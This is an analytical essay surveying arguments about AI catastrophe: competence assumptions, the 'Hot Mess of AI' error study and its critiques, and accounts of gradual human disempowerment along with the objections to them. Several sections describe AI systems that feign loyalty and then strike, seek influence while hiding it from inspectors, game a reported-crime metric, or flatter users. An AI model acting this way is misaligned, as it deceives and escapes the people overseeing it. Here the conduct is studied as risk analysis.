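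Another commenter hopes that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful, but accepts that tired and hurried people would still reverse a sign now and then. A third doubts that scenario writers assume as much competence as the post claims, and says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doesn't think the US government behaves competently in that story. Someone replies that the stories do assume some incompetence, but not enough.

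Different expectations about competence may explain a lot of the disagreement about AI risk in general. Optimists often argue that a particular method could make AI safe. Some pessimists agree that it could, but doubt that the people and companies involved would be competent enough to use it.

Whether this argument is about powerful AI depends on how good humanity's defences are. An AI slightly better than human experts would count as powerful if those defences were bad enough for it to win. It could then destroy the world without extraordinary abilities. The argument that a powerful AI would cause a spectacular catastrophe would therefore fail at its first premise, regardless of how the AI would use its abilities. The post's author still expects stronger systems to kill us if we survive the weaker ones.

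### AI that is worse than the people it replaces

AI might also ruin a society without matching its experts. In one fictional scenario, firms replace architects, therapists and other professionals with chatbots that do the work badly. The work is cheap, and customers notice its flaws only later, when they have mould on the walls and enormous cooling bills. As experts lose their jobs, fewer people can correct the AI's mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes cause blackouts, which companies blame on foreign saboteurs. Finally, an official connects an AI warning system to the US nuclear arsenal. The system has performed well in over a million hours of simulations, but it mistakes a group of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

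Parts of this scenario have precedents. Lawyers have submitted court documents containing material that a chatbot invented. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would replace staff with a chatbot, which then advised people with eating disorders to lose weight. The charity soon withdrew the chatbot. People often notice bad results and reverse the decisions that caused them, which may be why the whole scenario is unlikely.

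The scenario's author thinks it very unlikely and doubts that such misuse of AI would end the world. The scenario would require a few people to gain so much power that voters and regulators couldn't respond, and much of the public already distrusts technology companies. The author still finds it more plausible than the usual stories of superintelligence, because the technology wouldn't have to be nearly as capable. A friendly AI could also do just as much harm as a hostile one, and people might check its work less carefully.

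Better AI wouldn't necessarily remove this danger, which comes from people believing a system can do more than it can. A system that handles 99% of cases well could be more dangerous than one that handles 70%, because people would be more likely to leave it unsupervised.

However, the chatbots in this scenario couldn't defeat or displace humanity if they tried. People give them authority, and the deaths come from nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the selection argument, since weak systems could cause many catastrophes if people used enough of them carelessly. But the scenario isn't about powerful AI, which might still use astonishing means even if the scenario is entirely realistic.

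### Errors without a goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue the wrong aim or because they behave erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and compared the results. They divided the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers calculated *error-incoherence*, the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Here is an invented example in which the correct answer is 10.

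| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 half the time, 10.1 half the time | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The bias term measures how far the model's average prediction is from the correct answer, and the variance term measures how far individual predictions are from that average. Two other scoring methods gave similar results.

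The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were leading models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about risky behaviour, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve.

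The clearest result was that errors became more erratic the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions need more thought and could have caused this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were substantially more erratic.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In the imitation task, larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

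Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake, which could cause consistent errors that come to dominate as the model improves.

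The word "incoherence" caused much of the criticism. RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with how well an AI pursues its goals. As the last row of the table shows, a nearly perfect model gets the maximum incoherence score if its tiny errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer gets zero. A superintelligence could therefore count as more incoherent than a human and still dominate us.

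In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers agreed that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Another defended the main inference that if a model goes wrong in a different direction each time, its copies are less likely to pursue the same bad goal. The second researcher also expects trends measured in current models to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments can.

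RobertM also objects that the paper assumes that AIs won't deceive people. The researcher replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the AI acts, but an AI waiting for a chance to seize power could answer every test question correctly until then, so its hidden aim would add nothing to the measured bias.

*The Hot Mess of AI* may also misread its clearest result. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning can make only a few answers to a question look plausible, while a longer one can justify more. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

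Erratic errors can also have several causes. An AI may lose track of a safety instruction after thousands of words, fail to check whether an action is dangerous, or understand the danger and still choose badly. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that forgetting explains most of these errors. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the AI behaves better, but reports no results. Its author considers blundering AI the most pressing danger now, because companies keep deploying it in systems that many people depend on.

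Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, is more worried about errors that look consistent. She describes models that pass their standard checks while their answers gradually drift away from reality. Such drift would count as bias if the tests were kept up to date, but a hospital that reused an old test could easily miss it. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem because she founded a venture that aims to detect it.

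Even if AI systems do mostly fail erratically, erratic errors would be less likely than consistent ones to cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose copies of one AI run twenty nuclear power plants, and each has a 1% chance of causing a meltdown each year. If their errors are independent, we should expect a meltdown about once every five years, but twenty in the same year would be practically impossible. If the errors come from a flaw that all the copies share, all twenty plants could melt down together about once a century.

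A single error could still cause a catastrophe if the AI controlled nuclear weapons. Averaging several answers would help against random mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they combined, up to 32. They note that this is often impractical for real-world actions, which people can't undo. A government could instead require several warning systems to agree before anyone launched a missile, but this wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

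## The case that humans would lose control slowly and without a decisive event

Several researchers think that humans could lose control over a period of years, without a decisive event. Even an accidental nuclear war, started by a faulty warning system, would begin on a particular day. In these researchers' accounts, the changes that lead to the loss of control seem harmless or even welcome at the time, though some of the accounts still end in a sudden breakdown.

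### Hazards and weaknesses

Liu and colleagues, who first published their paper on boring apocalypses in 2018, borrow three terms from disaster research. A *hazard* is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. A *vulnerability* is a weakness within a society that makes it more likely to succumb, such as badly built houses. *Exposure* is the contact between the two. An earthquake does little harm if the houses are strong, or if nobody lives near it. They write this as a product:

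Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They give no units and don't use the formula to calculate anything, but because its terms are multiplied, making society less vulnerable to every hazard can reduce the total risk more than eliminating one hazard. Ten unrelated hazards, each with a 1% chance of striking this century and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, would together create a risk of about 1%. Eliminating one would reduce this to 0.9%. Strengthening society so that each hazard had only a 7.5% chance of ending civilisation would reduce it to 0.75%, even if all ten struck as often as before.

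Few measures protect against everything. Food reserves would help after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, but not against a hostile superintelligence. Liu and colleagues accept that a society's strength hardly matters against the largest hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" sorts vulnerabilities partly by how people come to have them. Some result from omission, such as our failure to deploy an asteroid defence when we have the technology for one. Others result from negligence, like the world's dependence on a few staple crops. People maintain others on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, which strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely. People also choose to stay exposed to known dangers. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent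 billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. A society might similarly keep depending on AI systems it knew to be risky, because it valued what they provided.

People who ask only whether an AI technology could kill everyone would overlook the dangers of AI surveillance. It might help the police catch someone who was engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government target its opponents, or reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would make deterrence less stable.

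Liu and colleagues blame the focus on single lethal events for this neglect. That focus also favours technical solutions, such as producing vaccines faster, and politicians may adopt a simple solution to avoid a more expensive reform. Humanity might then prevent a pandemic and a nuclear war, feel safe, and succumb to social conflict a few decades later.

Even a fragile society needs something to set off its collapse, though Liu and colleagues think a minor event could be enough, or many events that nobody notices. They cite the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that a single grain can bring down. "Boring" therefore describes the causes better than the collapse. Past collapses were local, and people elsewhere carried on, but Liu and colleagues argue that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. A collapse could therefore spread much further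 than before, though whether people could recover is a separate question.

### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two other ways humans might lose control, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The argument that humans would lose control slowly starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. If Alice's campaign wants Bob's vote, it can try different messages and see which ones work. But Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants, because the answer might take decades to emerge and he might not recognise it. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it speeds up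 progress towards easily measured goals more than towards hard-to-measure ones.

Reported crime is one of Christiano's examples of a misleading measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has 10,000 crimes a year and people report half of them. The city asks an AI to reduce the number of reports.

| Policy | Crimes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
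| Prevent some crimes | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| Make reporting harder | 11,000 | 30% | 3,300 |

An AI told to reduce a city's reported crime makes reporting harder, which cuts reports by 34% even though crime rises by 10%. The city might discover this by surveying residents, and then tell the AI to improve the survey results as well. The AI could do that by preventing more crimes or by making residents feel safer than they are.

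Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually society becomes too complicated to repair without AI, and people have to judge the repairs by another measure. Companies learn to profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about whether their money is achieving anything. Politicians pass laws that convince voters a problem has gone away.

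Many people would sense that something was wrong but struggle to say what. Incomes would rise for a while, and the forces taking control away from humans would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Countries that slowed down on AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

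"Slow" can be misleading here, because the whimper could happen quickly even without any single leap in technology. In the comments, Christiano says he expects AI to become potentially catastrophic only shortly before technology starts to change extremely fast. He writes that if people are building structures around the sun in 2050, they may not care much what happened in 2048 and 2049. He guesses that robots might take over about a year after things first went wrong.

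### How the slow story can end suddenly

Christiano's bang depends on AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by trying out a huge number of behaviors and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to systems with good results. Its scores may look the same as those of a system that only tries to do its job.

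He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals could lead an AI to seek influence, while its developers intended only one goal. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear unless people tried to prevent it.

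At first these systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one might fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If inspectors removed the untrustworthy systems, they would partly reward seeming nice, just as developers who penalise deception partly reward hiding it. The inspectors also have to understand more than the systems they inspect. Once AI systems can outthink people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and some of those might also seek influence.

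Once society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, an influence-seeking AI may gain more by preparing for the aftermath of a disaster than by continuing to behave well. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, their failure would put others in situations their training hadn't covered, and frightened people would make further mistakes. Unlike survivors of an ordinary disaster, these people would then have to live with AI systems they couldn't get rid of.

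One commenter objects that so many systems could turn on humans together only if they coordinated well, because any that acted early would alert people. The disaster might partly solve this problem, since every system could see it and treat it as an opportunity without contacting the others. But they would still have to judge the moment similarly, and some would probably misjudge it.

The breakdown could also happen without bloodshed. Generals might give an order and find that the automated army does not carry it out. They would presumably panic and try something else, but their other orders might fail too.

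The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies. He cited a Vox article that described Christiano's first scenario as human irrelevance. Christiano admitted that he hadn't made the end state clear, and said he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. He still prefers not to emphasise killer robots. People who picture them tend to look for a way to stop AI from killing anyone, and he thinks developers could probably prevent that for some time while humans still lost control. He thinks the dramatic picture makes people seriously underestimate how hard the problem is.

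### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of control in which no AI has to seek influence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Even a dictator has to keep the police on his side. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that we find it hard to appreciate because no society has ever existed without it.

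If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less, and employers would have good reasons to switch even if nobody wanted the overall result. A person takes years to train, but anyone with enough computers can copy an AI. Human workers also come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI systems have few comparable costs. Students have little reason to train for a profession that AI may soon take over. If they choose other fields, the profession runs short of people and employers rely on AI even more.

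Wages might rise at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every job. As long as some tasks still require people, cheap AI can make those tasks more valuable. So for a while, people would hear warnings about the loss of human influence while their pay was rising.

### A state that stops needing its workers

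The invented example below shows what might happen to a government when income moves from workers to automated companies. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the government taxes both wages and profits at 30%. Household income excludes earnings from shares.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
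| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 855 |
| Government payments to households | 0 | 400 |
| Household income after tax | 420 | 505 |

In this scenario, the economy and tax revenue have both tripled, and households have about 20% more to spend. But the share of government revenue that comes from workers has fallen from 60% to 5%. If ten companies of equal size earned all the profits, each would pay almost twice as much tax as all the workers together. A finance minister would therefore worry more about one of those companies moving abroad than about a general strike.

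Schools are an example of how this could affect policy. Suppose they cost the government 40 billion dollars a year, and wages would eventually be a third lower without them. Before automation, closing the schools would reduce wage tax revenue by 60 billion a year, so even a selfish government would keep them open. After automation, it would reduce revenue by only 15 billion. Voters could still insist on good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to provide them.

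Households would also depend on the government for about 79% of their income. Redistribution solves the problem of falling wages but gives the state a new way to pressure people, by threatening to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People try to make up for lost economic power by relying on the state at a time when the state has less reason to listen to them.

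The closest existing examples are *rentier states*, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can become more independent of their citizens and buy the loyalty of powerful groups. But Norway was already a democracy when it found a lot of oil, and it kept taxing its workers and is still a democracy. Oil money doesn't have to destroy democracy, though it may make it easier for a government to ignore its people where institutions are weak.

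An automated state could depend on its citizens even less than any oil state does, because AI could replace its police and soldiers as well as its taxpayers. Governments now have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A government with automated forces and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it properly began.

### How losses in one area spread to others

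Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it has usually disappeared with them. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and increasingly communicate with each other, a harmful belief could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and journalists and users did much to make Sydney famous, so this is only an early version of the problem.

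Governments can regulate companies and voters can replace governments, so culture, the economy and the state might correct each other. But companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that made automation more popular, earn more as a result, and spend some of the extra money on more lobbying. According to *Position*, a conference version of the paper, governments could also use AI to influence culture, which might make it harder for people to organise resistance.

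Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably but have little say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which make more elaborate art and have stronger ties to each other than ever, but have little influence over the countries they live in. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

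The second outcome needs a further step. In the example above, households could get by on 505 billion dollars as long as prices stayed the same. If competition from AI companies made the things people need two and a half times as expensive, that money would buy less than half of what people could afford before automation. A government would have plenty of revenue to increase the payments, so the argument depends on whether people would still have enough influence to make it do so.

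### Small harms and a triggering event

In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, society becomes visibly weaker as small harms reinforce each other and each shock leaves it less able to deal with the next. She compares this with climate change, where emissions that individually make almost no difference may together do irreversible damage.

Weakening a society makes it more likely to collapse, even if the shocks it faces get no worse. Suppose only a once-in-a-thousand-years shock could destroy a healthy society. That society's chance of collapse is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If many small harms weaken it until a once-in-twenty-years shock is enough, the chance rises to 5% a year, or more than 99% over a century. Historians might blame the final shock, although the society had survived similar ones before.

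Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made it nearly impossible to discuss politics sensibly, and criminals use household devices to get into people's homes. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to respond together. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

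This scenario shows how harms can combine, but it is a poor example of a modest shock causing a collapse, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A more convincing version would start with something people have already survived, such as a financial crisis or a regional blackout, and explain why they couldn't survive it this time.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole planet. The pandemic does show how far a shock can spread, but global connections also helped scientists share data and develop vaccines within a year. They can therefore make recovery easier as well as a crisis larger.

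She thinks people overlook accumulative risk because they treat AI's social harms and its existential risks as separate subjects. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about existential risk were different from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Because of this split, different researchers and regulators study each kind of harm, and nobody is responsible for working out what the harms might do together.

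In Kasirzadeh's account, people would see life get worse in many ways, and then a particular event would cause a collapse. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people might see the economy flourish and the power grid work perfectly while they lose their influence, and no final shock has to happen.

### Whether the AI has to be misaligned or powerful

The accounts also differ in what they assume about AI. In the table below, "as a group" means that no single system has to be able to defeat or displace humanity.

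| Account | Misaligned AI | Powerful AI | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Required, but may be minor |
| Christiano's whimper | Required | Required, as a group | Not required |
| Christiano's bang | Required | Required, as a group | Likely |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not required | Required, as a group | Not required |
| Kasirzadeh | Not required | Not required | Required |

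Whether the whimper scenario involves misaligned AI depends on what counts as the developer's intention. The AI that made it harder to report crimes did what the city asked but not what it wanted, which was less crime. Christiano treats this as a failure of alignment. A commenter quotes a later remark in which he also describes the catastrophic version as a form of misaligned power-seeking, the main thing that would make the loss of control permanent.

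Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the overall result even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. One AI might increase a firm's profits, another might help a minister stay in office, and a third might keep someone company in the evenings. Some critics doubt that AI systems that really served people would let this continue.

Kulveit and colleagues think that even if every AI obeys its owner, competition would push the owners to hand over their own decisions to AI, for the same reason that an investment firm might stop checking its AI's trades. If the owners kept control instead, a few rich people would end up ruling everyone else, which would be terrible but wouldn't mean that humanity as a whole had lost control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't guarantee power when technology changes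 quickly. The English aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the example doesn't show that machines could take power from owners.

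## Whether a slow loss of control would stay quiet

Many critics of gradual disempowerment accept that AI could weaken workers and voters, but doubt that this would continue quietly for years. Some expect people to revolt. Others think a hostile AI would strike suddenly, or that a friendly one would warn people in time. Not all of these objections are reassuring, because people could notice what was happening, fight it, and still lose.

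### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat society as a passive recipient of AI. Both accounts describe feedback loops that make the danger worse but leave out *negative feedback*, in which a growing harm provokes a reaction that slows it down.

The first missing mechanism Jedlička identifies is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation, even if they are wrong. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who lose their jobs because of bad management may blame AI, and their anger would still affect politics.

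People can then organise around what they believe. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks AI may threaten many highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a movement of people who have lost their work or independence to it.

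Early decisions and existing institutions could also send countries in different directions. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a long dispute about the width of railway tracks, and such standards are hard to change once people have come to rely on them. Decisions about who may copy and modify AI models could have similarly lasting effects. The European Union might cope better with job losses because of its stronger social security, while the Chinese government could control both the use of AI and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose their influence in the same way.

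His last mechanism, personal relationships, could lead to either acceptance or resistance. He cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and found comfort in them while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines may later defend them. Others may feel that a machine is controlling them and experience *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened.

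Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI strongly enough to change how it develops. This could happen before the AI exists. A prediction that AI will take over might therefore turn out false because people believed it and acted to prevent the takeover.

Schubert (2016) made a similar point in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. *Sleepwalk bias* is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. Forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and partly because they confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. For example, many people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, but programmers did a lot of work to prevent it.

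Schubert and Jedlička both use Karl Marx as an example. Schubert says Marx underestimated what the ruling classes would do to avoid a revolution. Jedlička points out that Marx's theory also inspired movements that contributed to the major conflicts of the 20th century. The same prediction can lead to reforms in one country and a revolution in another, so we can't assume that a warning about AI would have a calming effect.

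People do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. Readers of Schubert's post mention the 2008 financial crisis and the First World War, which diplomats failed to prevent during a crisis that lasted more than a month. Schubert replies that he claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. Testing this would require a representative sample of past predictions, not a list of famous successes or failures.

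He later added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. Here is how they might apply to a gradual loss of control.

| Condition | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|
| The disaster comes too fast | Possibly, if it takes a few years and laws take just as long |
| People can't easily tell whether it will happen | Yes, since incomes may be rising |
| Other concerns seem more urgent | Probably, because jobs and prices affect people sooner |
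| Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation | Probably, since countries that hold back may fall behind |
| The problem is harder than people thought | Unknown |

Sleepwalk bias is therefore a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to most predictions of disaster. Schubert himself suggested that advanced AI might meet the second condition.

Jedlička is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that corporate lobbying could get in the way. He is right that they say little about how a conflict would unfold, but his historical examples are better evidence that people would fight than that they would win. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government may emerge stronger from suppressing an uprising.

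The blogger thezvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that strikes and rebellions would lose their force, which is the main reply to the argument from resistance. In the earlier example of an automated state, wages fell from 60% to 5% of national income. If wages roughly reflect what workers contribute, a month-long general strike would have cost about 5% of a year's income before automation, but only about 0.4% afterwards. A few electricians could still do a lot of damage by refusing to maintain a data centre, at least until robots could replace them.

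Large protests can fail even without automation. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* gives the example of Belarus, where the people who protested after Alexander Lukashenko claimed an election victory seemed to have no bargaining power. The protests were loud, but Lukashenko remained in office.

People have the most leverage early on, when AI is making many of them richer and they have little reason to use that leverage. By the time they have a strong reason, they may have lost it. thezvi quotes the researcher Davidad, who expected that an irreversible loss of control might be one to five years away, but that extinction would take 10 to 20 years because robotics is difficult. If that is right, the largest protests could come after control has been irreversibly lost.

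### Whether a hostile AI would act gradually

A misaligned AI that openly took a little more power every year would give people many chances to stop it, and much of the public already distrusts AI. It would seem wiser for the AI to pretend to be loyal, as Yudkowsky expects, and then strike suddenly. Large governments make decisions slowly, so a fast AI could finish its attack before they agreed on a response.

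European colonial rule spread over several centuries, but some of the decisive defeats were quick and openly violent, and the people of a conquered capital would remember the year it fell. A loss of control to AI that was gradual overall might similarly include several sudden defeats.

This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI is openly hostile for years. It doesn't affect the main argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account people can lose control without any AI planning it. If a company replaces its accountants with AI, the public has nobody to fight except the company, and the company's customers may be pleased with the lower prices.

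An AI could also pretend to be loyal throughout a gradual loss of control, as the influence-seeking systems do in Christiano's "bang" scenario. Kulveit writes in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that the gradual problem "makes the risk of coups go up". A reader asked whether he meant coups by AI or by people using AI. Either seems possible, since a country whose army and administration no longer needed many people would be more vulnerable to both.

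A visible threat can also succeed gradually if it damages the defences against it. Some researchers call this a *disempowerment spiral*. To deal with a threat, a society has to understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. For example, criminals who want to control a city may corrupt the police and frighten witnesses, which makes it harder for the city to investigate them and lets them corrupt more people.

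Suppose a gang has 100 members and grows by 30% a year, while the police can arrest 50 members a year. The police could shrink the gang if they acted now. But each year they wait, the gang bribes or frightens enough officers to cut possible arrests by 10%.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang members | 100 | 130 | 169 |
| New members in the next year | 30 | 39 | about 51 |
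| Possible arrests in the next year | 50 | 45 | about 41 |

After two years, the police still have about 80% of their original strength, so someone who checked only that number might not worry. But the gang can already recruit members faster than the police can arrest them. Humanity would also have no outside help, whereas a real city could turn to the national government.

It may be hard to tell when a society has passed this point. A bank can seem sound for years and then collapse within days, because nobody knows whether it can repay its customers until they all ask for their money. Similarly, a government that has never tried to shut down an AI system may believe it can, and might find out only during an emergency that it can't.

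A slow loss of control could therefore still end in a sudden strike. People might gradually lose the ability to defend themselves and then face an attack that everyone could see. That attack would succeed because of the earlier, quieter changes.

### Whether AI advisers would warn people

An aligned AI, which does what its user intends, could warn people that they were about to lose control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this makes it hard to see how everyone could lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They would want to keep their positions, and truthful AI could help them recognise the danger and negotiate with each other.

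Ordinary people might still lose their influence, but to the owners of AI companies rather than to AI. The post roughly estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problems appear, because people will then understand them better and be able to use AI to help solve them.

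That last suggestion depends on people recognising the problems while they can still act. Waiting would make little sense if AI weakened people's judgement or bargaining power in the meantime. But if today's researchers prepare too early, they may spend years on a version of the problem that never occurs.

Competition is one reason good advice might not be enough. Suppose two companies have equally capable AIs. Company A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and company B gives its AI the same goal but requires that its human managers remain in charge. If checking with the managers slows B's AI down, A will probably win, and nobody at A will control the result.

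But B might not have to slow its AI down much. Its AI could pursue power in the same way as A's and let the managers decide later what to do with that power. This would be easy if the AI were reliably aligned. If it weren't, B might need to take time to make it trustworthy before giving it so much freedom.

Suppose either company could be up to three months ahead, every lead in that range is equally likely, and the winner gets everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B spends an extra month on alignment, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that work has a 50% chance of succeeding, B's managers end up in control in one case out of six. Caution cuts their chance to a third of what it was, but doesn't make their position hopeless.

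Whether caution sets B back once or repeatedly matters a great deal. If it takes 10% of B's resources once, B keeps the other 90%. If it makes B fall another 10% behind A every year, B will have only about 35% as much as A after ten years and 12% after twenty. People who expect AI to help solve alignment tend to think the setbacks will be temporary, while those who expect ever more complicated systems, each needing new checks, have more reason to think they will continue.

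Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that he doubts everyone will have a superintelligent AI adviser that faithfully represents them and runs "in your garage". A large company or a government will probably have created the adviser, and weaker AI systems will already have changed that organisation's goals. A citizen who asks how to regain influence over the government might receive honest but useless advice, because the government has forbidden the AI to help its opponents organise.

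This reply is more convincing about ordinary citizens than about the people who run the company or the government, who could presumably demand an adviser that served them personally. Kulveit thinks even powerful people often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A chief executive who refuses to automate may lose the job to someone more willing. But that executive has more options than an employee, and shareholders who understood they would lose everything could tell the company to stop.

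An adviser can also tell people the truth without changing their minds. Hugo Chávez could have consulted some of the world's best economists, but he still introduced price controls in Venezuela. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical world in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Developers gradually stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and may deceive themselves about what they are selling. People who still use truthful AI have little influence, because others treat their warnings as personal attacks.

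Even the post that describes this world says it isn't very likely. Customers can check whether an AI's code works or its medical advice helps, so developers have good reasons to make it truthful in many areas, and that might carry over to harder questions. Developers could also keep a truthful version for themselves. The scenario mainly shows that truthful advice requires customers who want it as well as engineers who can provide it.

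People may see no need for a warning, because losing influence can feel like gaining it. Someone who types a short instruction and gets a complete film seems to have become more powerful. Suppose a person used to make all 10 of the important decisions on a project each day, and now makes 20 while an AI makes 980. The person makes twice as many decisions as before, but only 2% of the total. This may be fine if the AI's decisions are good, but it becomes dangerous if the person can no longer tell when its decisions are bad.

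### Disagreements among supporters

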